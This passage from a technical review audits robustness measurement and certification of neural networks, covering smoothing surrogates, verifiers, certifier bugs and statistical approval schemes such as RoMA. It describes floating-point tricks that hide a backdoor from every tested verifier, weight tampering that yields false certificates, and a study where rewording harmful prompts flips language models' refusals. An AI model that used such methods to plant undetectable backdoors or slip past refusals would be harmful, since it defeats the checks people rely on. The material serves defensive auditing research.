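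Kalita and Singh tried such an attack, which searches for a wrong label that also survives the six perturbations. When the attack weighted stability heavily, the consistency score's AUROC at 4/255 fell from 0.81 to 0.09, but the share of attacks that changed the label fell from 98% to 6%. A moderate weight worked better for the attacker: 70% of attacks still succeeded, and the AUROC fell to 0.67. They tried only one form of adaptive attack, and others may well be more effective.

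### Predictions that are stable and wrong

OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans in four classes, shows how far stability and correctness can diverge. One CNN was right on only 63% of the test scans, yet its label stayed the same in 91% of the perturbation trials. (The 2° rotation happened to leave these small images unchanged, which raises the second figure a little.)

Part of the cause is that the class proportions differ between the training and test data. In the training data, 47% of scans are normal and 8% show drusen, which are deposits under the retina. In the test data, each class makes up 25%. The network learned to choose drusen rarely and recognised only 12% of the drusen scans. Its wrong answers on those scans were as stable as its other answers.

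A simple correction divides each class's share of the test data by its share of the training data and adds the logarithm of the result to that class's logit. This raises the drusen logit by ln(0.25/0.08) = 1.14 and lowers the normal logit by 0.64. On average across the 33 OCTMNIST runs on CNNs, the correction raised the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53%. It also closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and the average consistency score. The cause of the remaining gap is unknown.

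Kalita and Singh then produced the same effect on purpose by removing 98% of the bird and cat images from the CIFAR-10 training data. The network recognised only 9% of birds and cats in the test set, but its labels for them stayed the same in 82% of the trials. A developer who measures stability without labels would not notice this failure, so a stability report needs to include the accuracy for each class.

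### Networks that predict a smoothing radius

Counting the votes for a smoothing certificate takes thousands of model runs per image. Two projects therefore train a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean image in a single run.

*Accelerated Smoothing* (Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta, 2024) counted 100,000 votes for each CIFAR-10 training image and trained a surrogate on the counts. The counting took about 180 to 190 hours. For a new image, the smoothed classifier still chooses the label from 100 noisy copies, and the surrogate predicts the vote share used to compute the radius. This cut the time per image from 11.5 seconds to about 0.02 seconds.

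The method then computes a confidence limit as if the predicted share came from 100,000 real votes. That limit allows for sampling error but not for the surrogate's error, which is much larger. At two noise levels, the predicted radius was larger than the sampled one for 18.7% to 22.9% of test images. These figures count only images for which both radii were at least 0.25. The average excess was 27% to 37%.

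A sampled radius is a cautious estimate, but this explains little of the surrogate's excess. At σ = 0.25, the overestimated images had an average sampled radius of about 0.53. With 100,000 votes and 99.9% confidence, a sampled radius of that size is only about 0.01 too low, while the surrogate's predictions were 0.12 to 0.14 higher on average. The smoothed classifier may still be stable at the predicted distance, but the votes are not sufficient proof of it.

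Certified accuracy does not reveal these errors because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.5, one surrogate gave a certified accuracy of 43.1% and sampling gave 42.7%, even though many individual radii were wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a stronger mathematical basis.

In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) add a calibration step. Their surrogate is a copy of the original model with its last layer retrained to predict vote shares. On a set of calibration images, they count real votes and record how far each predicted share exceeds a lower confidence limit on the real one. They choose an offset large enough to cover all but a permitted fraction of these errors, and subtract it from every later prediction before computing the radius.

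The offset grows quickly as the permitted fraction shrinks. Park and colleagues report the offsets below for CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, and the smoothing formula gives the radii:

| Permitted failures | Offset | Radius if the predicted share is 95% | Largest radius for any image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

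By comparison, 10,000 real votes that all agree prove a radius of 0.80 with 99.9% confidence.

The main result of *RRISE* is that the surrogate's certified accuracy is within 0.84 percentage points of the sampled figure on four datasets. This comparison allows a 25% failure rate and appears to leave out the offset. On CIFAR-100, the offset at the 5% level is 0.57. Subtracting it reduces even a predicted share of 100% to 43%, below the 50% that a certificate requires, so no image can receive a radius. Yet the paper reports a certified accuracy of 33.91% at every level, including this one. The 0.84-point gap therefore probably comes from predictions without the offset subtracted.

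*RRISE* also reports up to 1.91 times the certified accuracy of Accelerated Smoothing on the harder datasets, but its surrogate started from the trained model, while Accelerated Smoothing's started from random weights. When both started from the trained model, Accelerated Smoothing reached 40.0% on CIFAR-100 and the best version of RRISE reached 35.8%.

The surrogate saves computation for a system that handles many images. Training it requires 10,000 votes for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so it reduces total computation only after about 50,000 new images. Compared with methods that stop sampling early when the vote is clear, it does so only after about 200,000.

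### Whether a predicted radius is a certificate

Even after calibration, a predicted radius does not certify the individual input. A sampled certificate can also be false, but its chance of failure comes from the random noise and has the same limit for every input, which the developer can make as small as desired by taking more samples. A surrogate gives the same wrong radius every time it is run on the same image, and calibration limits only how many images get a wrong radius.

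Failures can also concentrate among the images that receive a radius. Park and colleagues state that when the corrected share is above one half, the radius is valid with the chosen probability, but their proof supports this only as an average over all images. If the method allows failures on 25% of images and half of all images receive a radius, up to half of those radii could be too large.

Attackers are a further problem because RRISE returns the label of the surrogate, which is an ordinary network. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier around images from the calibration distribution. An image altered to fool the surrogate no longer comes from that distribution, so the guarantee does not cover the radius the surrogate gives it.

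Zargarbashi and colleagues designed their method, ProxC, to cover altered images. They run the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled calibration images. For each new image, they add noise once, run the model, and approve the prediction if the score for the predicted class exceeds a threshold. Because of the noise, the chance of approval changes only gradually as the image is altered, as with the votes in randomized smoothing. ProxC guarantees that, for any attacker who cannot see the noise in advance, the chance that an image is both approved and has a changed label is at most 5%, averaged over images.

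To allow for changes of up to r, the threshold has to keep false approvals on the calibration images below a stricter level:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ)

With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, this is 2.7%. At r = 0.75 it is 0.08%, which would take at least 1,200 calibration images to establish. Zargarbashi and colleagues used at most 500, so this version of the method cannot approve any images at that radius. A variant that runs the model up to 20,000 times on each calibration image approved up to 38.9% of ImageNet images at r = 0.75.

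On ImageNet at r = 0.14, ProxC approved 56.1% of images, while the full certificate covered 70.1%. The measured rate of false approvals was 2.29%. Choosing the label takes 50 model runs with either method, and approval then takes one more instead of 1,950, so the total falls from 2,000 to 51.

Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for work that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate. They warn that the error rate can exceed 5% for a particular class, and that the guarantee fails if an attacker can choose which images to start from.

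## What certificates deliver when they are audited

A certified radius comes with a stronger guarantee than a measured or predicted one, but the program that computes it may run out of time, prove a radius far smaller than the true one, or contain a mistake. A fair comparison with measurement therefore has to use the certificates that real tools produce.

### How far verifiers reach

Exact verifiers still handle only small networks. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that proves stability when an attacker may change a few pixels by any amount. This is difficult because there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels from a 28 × 28 image.

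The tool first computes a linear lower bound on the predicted class's lead. Changing five pixels can reduce this bound by at most the sum of the five largest single-pixel effects, so the tool does not have to try every combination. If the lead could still vanish, the tool divides the combinations into groups, such as those with at least two changed pixels inside a chosen region, and bounds each group separately. It keeps dividing the groups that fail, down to single combinations if necessary, and passes those to an exact solver.

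Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks with 384 to 34,688 neurons, on a server with four high-end graphics cards. They allowed 30 minutes per image, or an hour for the largest network. For all but the CIFAR-10 network, they first ran an attack on the images, then tried to verify the survivors. The table adds up their results for the 11 networks, all for MNIST or Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), that they tested at every budget with 100 images each:

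| Pixels the attacker may change | Survived the attack (of 1,100) | Verified | Survived but not verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 940 | 940 | 0 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 10 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 99 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 279 |

At three pixels, the verifier proved that every image that survived the attack was stable, so the attack had missed no label changes. An evaluator with only the attack would have reported the correct robust accuracy. At six pixels, the verifier did not prove 43% of the survivors stable. The attack may have missed label changes on some of these images, and the verifier may have run out of time on others that are stable.

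Larger problems quickly become difficult. On CIFAR-10, the team tried only three pixels and ten images. The tool verified four of the five images that had no known attack. On the largest network, it verified eight of ten images, averaging 13 minutes each.

Lipschitz certificates need only one run of a specially built network and scale to much larger models. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, notes that recent work applies them to models with billions of parameters. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network's margin of 10.2 falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, while a network with a bounded Lipschitz constant has a certified radius of about 0.24. In their October 2026 review, they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

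No common ranking covers all the methods. The verification competition VNN-COMP provides shared benchmarks and a prescribed computing environment, but Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that it compares only bound-propagation tools and leaves out randomized smoothing and Lipschitz certificates.

### Verified and empirical accuracy on CIFAR-10

The best empirical robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Brau and colleagues' review is 74%, from a network trained on 300 million generated images. They give no certified accuracy for the same norm and radius. Even if they did, the two best accuracies would probably come from different networks, because adversarial training produces no guarantee and Lipschitz certificates need a specially designed network. The gap between the two accuracies would then include the accuracy lost by making a network certifiable, as well as any looseness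 in the proofs.

Attacking and certifying the same network avoids this problem. Murray did this for a CIFAR-10 network designed for Lipschitz certification, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141. A change of this size, spread evenly over the image, shifts each colour value by less than one brightness step. The certifier proved about 46% of test images stable, and attacks changed the label of 33.4%. The other 20.5% are undecided, so the stable share is between 46% and 67%. Verified robust accuracy, which counts only stable images that are also classified correctly, was 36%.

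More training data raises certified accuracy, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 experiment in which each doubling of the training set raised it by about 5%.

### Why attack radii exceed certified radii

*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) found that attack radii were on average 3.4 times the certified ones. The model predicts a handwritten digit's rotation angle instead of its class, and a prediction counts as stable if it moves by no more than 10°.

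Like randomized smoothing for classifiers, their method runs the model on many noisy copies of the input, but it averages the outputs instead of counting votes. From the same copies it estimates the variance C of the outputs and the slope G of the averaged prediction. It then calculates how far the prediction could move for any model with these values. In its simpler form, the largest possible shift at distance R is

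G·R + √(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²)

and the certified radius is the distance at which this reaches 10°, or 0.175 radians.

Suppose σ = 0.5, C = 0.25 and G = 0.4. The formula gives a certified radius of 0.24. If the averaged prediction really does change at a steady 0.4 radians per unit of distance, the true radius is 0.175/0.4 = 0.44. The certificate is smaller because it has to cover every other model with the same variance and slope, including models whose predictions change faster further out. (The version that Zhang and Frank audited also uses the average output and the limits on the angle, which makes it tighter.)

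The audit covered 100 images, certified at σ = 0.5 and attacked with projected gradient descent. The attack found no violation for 18 images up to its search limit of 5.0, and these were excluded. For the other 82, the certified radius averaged 0.146 and the attack radius 0.504. The ratio of attack radius to certified radius had a mean of 3.41 and a median of 3.48.

Leaving out the 18 images lowers the mean considerably. The paper's other averages imply that these images had certified radii of about 0.2, so their ratios would be around 25 or more. Including them would raise the mean to at least 7 across all 100 images, though the median would rise much less.

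The factor of 3.4 combines the error in the certificates with the error in the attack. The certified radii are 3.4 times too small if the attack found the nearest violation every time, but they could be almost exact if it missed much closer ones. The 18 excluded images suggest that the attack was sometimes weak. A change of length 5 can turn 25 pixels from black to white, and it would be surprising if no such change could move the predicted angle by 10°.

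On the toy MNIST network described at the start, where the exact radius was known, nearly all of the gap came from looseness in the proof. Nobody knows the exact radius for the smoothed model here.

Comparing two certifiers can also reveal a loose proof. On Murray's Fashion-MNIST network, the Lipschitz method gave a verified robust accuracy of 79.5% for an ℓ2 ball. DeepPoly, a bound-propagation method, reached only 49.4% for an ℓ∞ ball that lies entirely inside the ℓ2 one. Any image that is stable in the larger ball is also stable in the smaller one. If rounding is ignored, at least 30% of the test images were therefore stable in the smaller ball, but DeepPoly failed to prove it.

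Two of Zhang and Frank's 100 certificates were too large. In the worse case, the attack found a violation at 0.39 times the certified radius. Zhang and Frank attribute the failures to sampling error, since their confidence limits allow about 5% of certificates to fail. Those limits also rely on a normal approximation that is not guaranteed to hold for finite samples. They count the other 98 certificates as sound, but the attack may have missed violations, so the error rate is at least 2%.

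### Errors inside the certifier

A smoothing certificate's stated guarantee accounts for sampling error but usually not for rounding error. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. Jin and colleagues looked for label changes that rounding had left inside certified radii. For a linear classifier, they moved the input straight towards the decision boundary by exactly the certified radius, then tried thousands of neighbouring floating-point values. For neural networks, they found a label-changing image, then checked whether a verifier would certify the model as stable at that image's distance from the original, which a correct verifier would never do.

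The verifier β-CROWN certified 53 of 2,078 images on a network with a single hidden unit. A mixed-integer solver certified 1,531 of 9,671 images on an ordinarily trained network with 100 hidden units. Both the verifier and the solver are versions of widely used tools.

Many of these errors may be far too small to matter in practice. The computed distances to the altered images are also rounded, so some of those images may lie just outside the certified radius. When Jin and colleagues used a guaranteed upper limit on the distance instead, their highest success rate on linear MNIST classifiers fell from 23% to 0.16%. They did not apply this stricter test to the neural networks.

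The size of the error depends on the model and the input, so subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not solve the problem. Jin and colleagues could construct linear classifiers whose labels changed within the certified radius even after subtracting 0.1. They fixed this with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. The lower limit of the final interval becomes the certified radius. With this change, their attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded.

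Programming mistakes can cause much larger errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three faults in a published Lipschitz certifier while designing one whose code they could prove correct.

The most serious fault was a bug that made the certifier greatly underestimate the Lipschitz constant when a layer had very small weights. To exploit it, the auditors trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy and no special robustness, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. These changes cancel, so the network behaved as before and its true Lipschitz constant stayed essentially the same, but the certified radii became far too large.

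At an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, the certifier reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42%. Tobler and colleagues then found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the 10,000 test points, and the certifier had called all 8,682 robust. The true robust accuracy was therefore at most about 13%.

Another bug made the certifier approve any input whose class scores were all equal. Such an input is on a decision boundary, so its stability radius is zero. An attacker who knows the network's weights can use gradient descent to find an input whose scores are all zero, and the certifier then approves it at any radius. The remaining bug was a rounding error that reduced the Lipschitz constant of a network with tiny weights to exactly zero.

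Tobler and colleagues reported the two bugs to the developers and wrote a replacement in Dafny, a language in which a computer checks that the code meets its specification. The replacement uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. They also replaced power iteration, the usual method of estimating each layer's constant. Power iteration approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the constant too small and the certificate too large. Their method approaches the value from above, so stopping early only makes the certificate smaller.

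### Errors in the running network

A perfect certifier can still be wrong about a deployed network because the network's own calculations involve rounding. For example, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 instead of the 1 that 64-bit arithmetic gives.

*No Soundness in the Real World* uses this difference to hide a backdoor. A unit inside the network computes such a sum, and the result switches the network between normal and malicious behaviour. One MNIST network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. All ten verifier set-ups in the study missed a backdoor of this kind.

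The order of additions can also act as a trigger. One network, running on a graphics card with the PyTorch library, failed when it received images one at a time but worked normally in batches of ten. All ten set-ups caught that backdoor, but a version with a harder sum fooled every one of them. (It did not misbehave in any of the eight environments in the study, though other orders of addition would trigger it.)

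*No Soundness in the Real World* proposes no fix. It suggests that a verifier would have to know the exact precision, rounding rules and order of operations used in deployment, which is realistic only if these never vary. Measurement has an advantage because a test on the deployed system includes its real arithmetic. Measuring ordinary accuracy in the 32-bit environment would immediately show that the network was broken, but a test in a different environment would miss the fault, as the verifiers did.

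Murray tested whether rounding errors could make certificates wrong even when they came from the certifier that Tobler and colleagues had proved correct. In three 32-bit networks run in the ordinary way, Murray found label changes inside certified radii. Lipschitz certificates tend to be conservative, but not by enough to absorb the rounding errors in these cases. The radii involved were only about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search around every certified test image found no label changes.

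The result changed when Murray tampered with the weights. In the MNIST network, Murray added one million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. These steps would cancel almost completely in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so large rounding errors remain after the subtraction.

The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of them at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the radius that the network labeled differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10.

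Attacking certified points is a useful audit, but how well it works depends on how common the errors are. In the case Tobler and colleagues constructed, about 88% of certified points had adversarial examples, so attacking a handful would have exposed the fault. On Murray's altered MNIST network, the rate was 0.25%, or 24 points. An auditor would need to attack about 1,200 certified points to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

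Murray's repair adds an allowance for rounding to the certification test. The margin now has to exceed the Lipschitz constant times the radius, plus a bound on how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the ball. A developer can tighten this bound before deployment by running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring how large its internal values and rounding errors really are. The repaired certifier rejected every point with a known counterexample, and it certified nothing at the usual radii on the tampered networks. These are the costs in verified robust accuracy on ordinary networks:

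| Network | Rounding ignored | Worst-case allowance | Allowance tightened by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (letters and digits) | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

The repair lowers verified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where the worst-case allowance removes more than half of it. The repair doesn't lower verified accuracy on any of these networks in 64-bit arithmetic, but the certifier can't prove anything in 16-bit arithmetic. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the figures come from a separate Python program that has no machine-checked proof.

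### What a valid certificate says about one input

Cullen and colleagues argue that people misread certified radii even when the certifier has no faults and the radius is correct. The radius bounds only the distance to the nearest label change, so an input that an attacker has already altered can have a certificate, as can one that the model misclassifies. But papers often describe the radius as a safe distance to the nearest adversarial example, which suggests that the input itself is genuine and its label correct.

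The linear classifier from the start of the report shows how this happens. The input (2, 1) has a score of 5 and a stability radius of 1. An attacker who moves it a distance of 2 straight across the boundary reaches (0.8, −0.6), where the score is −5 and the stability radius is again 1. A certifier would approve both inputs at that radius, even though they have opposite labels.

The attacker in this example had to move the input further than the certified radius. An attacker limited to less than 1 could not have changed the label. A certificate for the altered input would have shown this, by the inference-time theorem of Mangal and colleagues. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label cannot change if the attacker's limit is known and the certificate covers it. They object that nobody enforces such a limit on real attackers, who may also rotate an image or use a different norm.

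A missing certificate can be a reason for caution, but neither a certificate nor its absence proves whether an input was attacked. On Murray's CIFAR-10 network, a fifth of the test images had neither a certificate nor a known attack, and some of these may well be stable. They therefore go too far in concluding that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers, because someone who can see an input's certified radius can skip the region inside it and start searching further out. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. The risk is mainly for systems that return a radius with each prediction. An offline report that gives only the share of stable test points does not reveal where to search around a new input.

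Supporters of certification can reply that even a limited guarantee improves security. Cullen and colleagues answer that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other protections. They compare certification with differential privacy, where formal guarantees can become advertising, but they present no study of how certificate users behave. Their argument is a good reason to state the norm, the radius and the model's accuracy next to every certificate.

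Attack distances can be misread in the same way, so this misreading is not a reason to prefer them. An attack distance describes how far an input is from a label change, without showing whether the label is correct or the input genuine. It can also shrink whenever someone finds a better attack. A valid certificate holds against every attack within its radius, including those not yet invented, as long as the model and its arithmetic stay the same.

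## Use on language models and in safety approval

Measured stability is most useful where certificates are unavailable. The largest network in the exact-verification experiments above had 34,688 neurons, while many language models have billions of parameters, and Levy and colleagues regard formal verification of such models as impractical. Regulators face the same difficulty when deciding whether to approve a system whose stability nobody can prove.

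### What replaces the perturbation ball in text

Text is made of separate words, so it has no equivalent of a slight change to a pixel. An evaluator therefore has to choose a set of changes to the text that should not affect the model's decision.

Typing errors are the simplest changes to test. A sentence of 100 letters has 2,500 variants with exactly one wrong letter, few enough to test them all. A draft standard on statistical methods from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) gives two similar tests: swapping neighbouring letters at random, and adding a random web address to the end of a social media post.

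Another option is to replace a word with one of its neighbours in an embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. A similarity threshold then serves as the radius. Paraphrases are closer to what users really do, but there is no natural way to measure the distance between them, so a person or another model has to judge whether the meaning has changed.

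All of these changes can alter the right answer. One wrong letter turns "not good" into "now good", and embeddings often place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together because they appear in similar sentences. A model should change its answer in these cases, so counting every flip as instability makes it look less stable than it is.

Chatbots produce free text, so the evaluator first has to reduce each reply to a decision, such as whether the model refused a request. Many chatbots also generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different decisions on different runs. The flip rate will include these random changes unless the evaluator measures how often they occur without any rewording.

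### RoMA on a sentiment classifier

Levy and colleagues applied RoMA, the curve-fitting method described earlier, to two versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. The versions were the best-performing and last checkpoints from a single training run that taught the model to label sentences as positive or negative.

For word substitutions, the team generated up to 1,000 variants of each of 1,821 test sentences, using neighbours with an embedding similarity of at least 0.65. For typing errors, they replaced single letters. The scores give the average share of variants for which the model's confidence in the right label stayed above 50%:

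| Change | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Similar words | 97.18% | 96.60% |
| Typing errors, 500 variants of each of 500 sentences | 94.44% | 93.94% |
| Typing errors, every variant of all 1,821 sentences | 94.61% | 93.84% |

For the better checkpoint, about one typing error in 19 changed the label, compared with one word substitution in 35. Levy and colleagues suggest that choosing models for accuracy may also favor more stable ones, but two checkpoints from one training run are very little evidence for that.

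RoMA assumes that confidence scores follow a normal distribution, but they often did not. With word substitutions, the scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences on the best checkpoint and 75% on the last. With typing errors, they were not normal even after the transformation that RoMA applies to skewed data, so its guarantee did not hold.

The estimates for typing errors were still within 0.2 percentage points of the exhaustive count. But as in the earlier check against exact counts, label changes were common enough to count directly (roughly 14,000 among 250,000 variants), so this agreement doesn't show that the fitted curve works when the normality assumption fails. Direct counting would also have needed only the model's labels, whereas RoMA needs confidence scores, which some suppliers don't reveal.

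### Rewording a harmful request

BERT is tiny by current standards, and a film review is a low-stakes input. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a more worrying result from 2025, in which small changes to a prompt's wording or format made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5% to 20%.

Like any average flip probability, this rate does not show how the flips are distributed across requests. If every rewording of a refused request had an independent 5% chance of success, a user would need 14 attempts for a better than even chance of getting an answer. If instead 5% of requests flipped under every rewording and the rest never did, trying more rewordings of the same request would not help. An evaluator can distinguish the two cases by testing many rewordings of each request and reporting the results for each request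 separately.

People who make harmful requests have a reason to search for wording that works. The flip probability under random rewording therefore understates the risk they pose, just as testing an image classifier with random noise understates the risk from an attack.

### How gRoMA averages over inputs

RoMA scores one input at a time, but a regulator needs to know about a whole class of inputs. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, extended the method as follows:

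1. Draw a number of labelled inputs from one class, such as images of ships.
2. Discard those that the model misclassifies.
3. Run RoMA on each of the others.
4. Average the scores, and use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error in the average.

In a test on a CIFAR-10 network, with 100 images per class and random perturbations of up to 0.04 under the ℓ∞ norm, gRoMA's scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. Under gRoMA's formal definition, a perturbation is harmless if it changes the model's confidence in the class by less than a chosen amount, here 0.07, so the scores are not exactly the share of perturbations that leave the label unchanged.

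Step 2 leaves out errors on unperturbed images, which are the larger problem. The network misclassified 6.3% of these images in the test set, 13 times the 0.48% by which the lowest stability score fell short of 100%. A report that gives only the gRoMA score would omit most of the errors users will encounter.

The error bound is also much weaker than it looks. The team calculated that the chance of an average being off by more than 5 percentage points was below 0.16% for ships and lower for the other classes. The calculation relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires limits that no individual score can cross. With the natural limits of 0 and 1, the inequality shows only that the chance of 100 images overstating the true average by more than 5 points is at most 61%.

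Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz got their much smaller figure by assuming that the scores were normally distributed and setting the limits at five standard deviations on either side. That assumption can't be right for ships. The 0.16% implies a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, and the average is only 0.48 points below the maximum of 100%, so a normal distribution would put about 40% of the scores above the maximum. More plausibly, most images scored close to 100% and a few scored much lower. For example, 97 images at 100% and three at 84% would give the same average and standard deviation.

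With 600 images per class, Hoeffding's inequality would limit any overstatement to 5 points at 95% confidence, without assuming normality. Even that margin would be far wider than the 0.39-point gap between the highest and lowest scores, so the test can't support the claim that aeroplanes were more robust than other classes. The aeroplane images also showed only one type of airliner, the Airbus A320-200.

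### An authority sets the limit and a test checks it

Levy and Perl propose a two-stage process for approving high-risk AI systems using RoMA and gRoMA. They argue that laws and frameworks in Europe, the United States and China require or encourage developers to control risk, but none gives a number for acceptable risk.

In the first stage, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and an input domain, meaning the range of wording, formatting or sensor noise that the system must tolerate. Levy and Perl compare this to setting a speed limit, which accepts some accidents in return for mobility. In the second stage, a statistical test computes an upper limit on the system's failure rate, and the system passes if that limit is no higher than the acceptable probability. The developer must repeat the test after a significant update.

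Publishing the limit first prevents developers from choosing a lenient threshold after seeing the results, and it lets anyone with access to the system repeat the test and challenge a pass. This part of the proposal doesn't depend on RoMA and would work just as well with a direct count of failures. A pass is a statistical claim about a population of inputs and gives no certified radius for any of them, although Levy and Perl call it a certificate.

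The proposal is weaker where RoMA's normality assumption fails. One of the two fallbacks is to test every possible perturbation, which is rarely feasible. The other is to narrow the input domain until the scores look normal, and to state which inputs are no longer covered. For example, Levy and Perl suggest replacing typing errors with word substitutions. But users will still make typing errors, and changing the domain to suit the test undermines the rule that the authority fixes the domain in advance.

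Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks from their claims, following the aviation practice of treating failures as random events. This is consistent with what RoMA measures, but it doesn't suit their own example of harmful requests well, because the person choosing the words may be trying to defeat the system.

### The braking example

Levy and Perl's case study is an automatic emergency braking system that has to recognise pedestrians. The limit is 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour, which aviation applies to critical functions such as flight control. They divide this limit among three kinds of fault: glare, a scratched lens and thermal noise in the sensor. They multiply each fault's failure probability by a weight for how often the fault occurs, and the sum of these products must not exceed 10⁻⁹.

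Suppose glare is present 10% of the time, scratches 1% and thermal noise always. The authority could then allow these failure rates:

| Fault | Weight | Permitted failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Scratched lens | 0.01 | 30 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Thermal noise | 1 | 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

These weights and limits are invented for illustration. Engineers can use the budget to see which faults need the most work, and a rare fault gets a looser limit.

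Levy and Perl describe the case study as a proof of concept. They report no trained network, sample size or measured failure rate, so the case study shows how the procedure would run but not that any system could pass it.

As described, the test would also start only from images that the network classifies correctly, so a pedestrian it misses in perfect conditions would not count against the limit.

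The limit also can't be compared directly with RoMA's estimate, because the limit is per hour and the estimate is a probability per perturbed image. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames per hour. If an error on any one frame caused a failure, and errors on different frames were independent, the limit per frame would be about 10⁻¹⁴. Neither condition is realistic, because braking systems can combine several frames and neighbouring frames are very similar. A developer would need a model of the complete braking system to convert between the two.

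### Three billion trials without a failure

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ takes about 3 billion independent trials without a failure, by the rule of three. If each trial is an hour of driving, one car driving nonstop would need about 342,000 years. A fleet of a million cars, each driving an hour a day, would need a little over eight years, with no failures and no changes to the model during that time.

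Levy and Perl say that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size for 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, but they do not give the result. It is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ trials, or 500 million times the 4.6 billion that an exact calculation requires when there are no failures. At a million model runs per second, that many trials would take about 73,000 years.

Simulating the perturbations makes 3 billion model runs feasible, since they take three and a half days at 10,000 runs per second. But the trials have to be independent draws from the conditions the system will face, and 30 million perturbed copies of each of 100 photographs provide at most 100 independent draws. By the reasoning of the 59-point test, even if no photograph produces a failure, the 95% upper limit on the overall failure rate cannot fall below about 3%, however many copies of each the developer tests.

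RoMA avoids the large sample by extrapolating, which has the weakness described earlier. Under a normal curve, the probability of a value more than six standard deviations above the mean is about 10⁻⁹, but the highest of 1,000 samples is typically only a little over three above it. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling could miss a narrow region of dangerous inputs, which could lead to the approval of an unsafe system.

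The comparison with aviation also leaves out how aircraft software is approved. As Levy and Perl explain, engineers trace each requirement through a controlled development process, review the source code and analyse its structure. Nobody can inspect a neural network's weights this way, so Levy and Perl propose sampling instead, which keeps aviation's failure limit but removes much of the evidence used to show that software meets it.

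Redundancy could reduce the testing needed. If a camera system and a radar system fail independently, and the car fails to brake only when both do, each can have a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Showing that takes around 95,000 failure-free hours for each system. Proving independence is then the main difficulty, since heavy rain may affect both. For a single system with a limit of 1 in 1,000, the 2,995 failure-free inputs calculated earlier are enough, and the two-stage procedure becomes practical.

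### The ISO/IEC 24029 standards

Existing standards allow statistical evidence of stability but do not treat it as proof. The ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks began with an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods (ISO, 2021). In Part 2, on formal methods, ISO (2023) says that statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system keeps its performance under varying conditions, but that proving this requires formal analysis.

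Part 3 covers statistical methods. In the December 2025 draft, ISO describes estimating the probability of a violation through rare-event simulation or multi-level splitting. A network counts as locally robust if the estimate is below a limit fixed before the assessment. The draft sets no numerical limit, since the choice depends on the task and its context. By June 2026, ISO had registered the final draft for formal approval.

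A developer could therefore follow the draft and describe a network as "locally robust" even though some perturbations inside the ball change its label. ISO acknowledges in the same draft that these methods are "not sound". It also restricts CLEVER-type slope estimates to comparing models, which is sensible given how often CLEVER scores exceeded known attack distances. When a developer moves a network to different hardware or arithmetic, ISO recommends testing the effect statistically, which could catch some of the rounding faults that verifiers miss.

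### Aviation guidance

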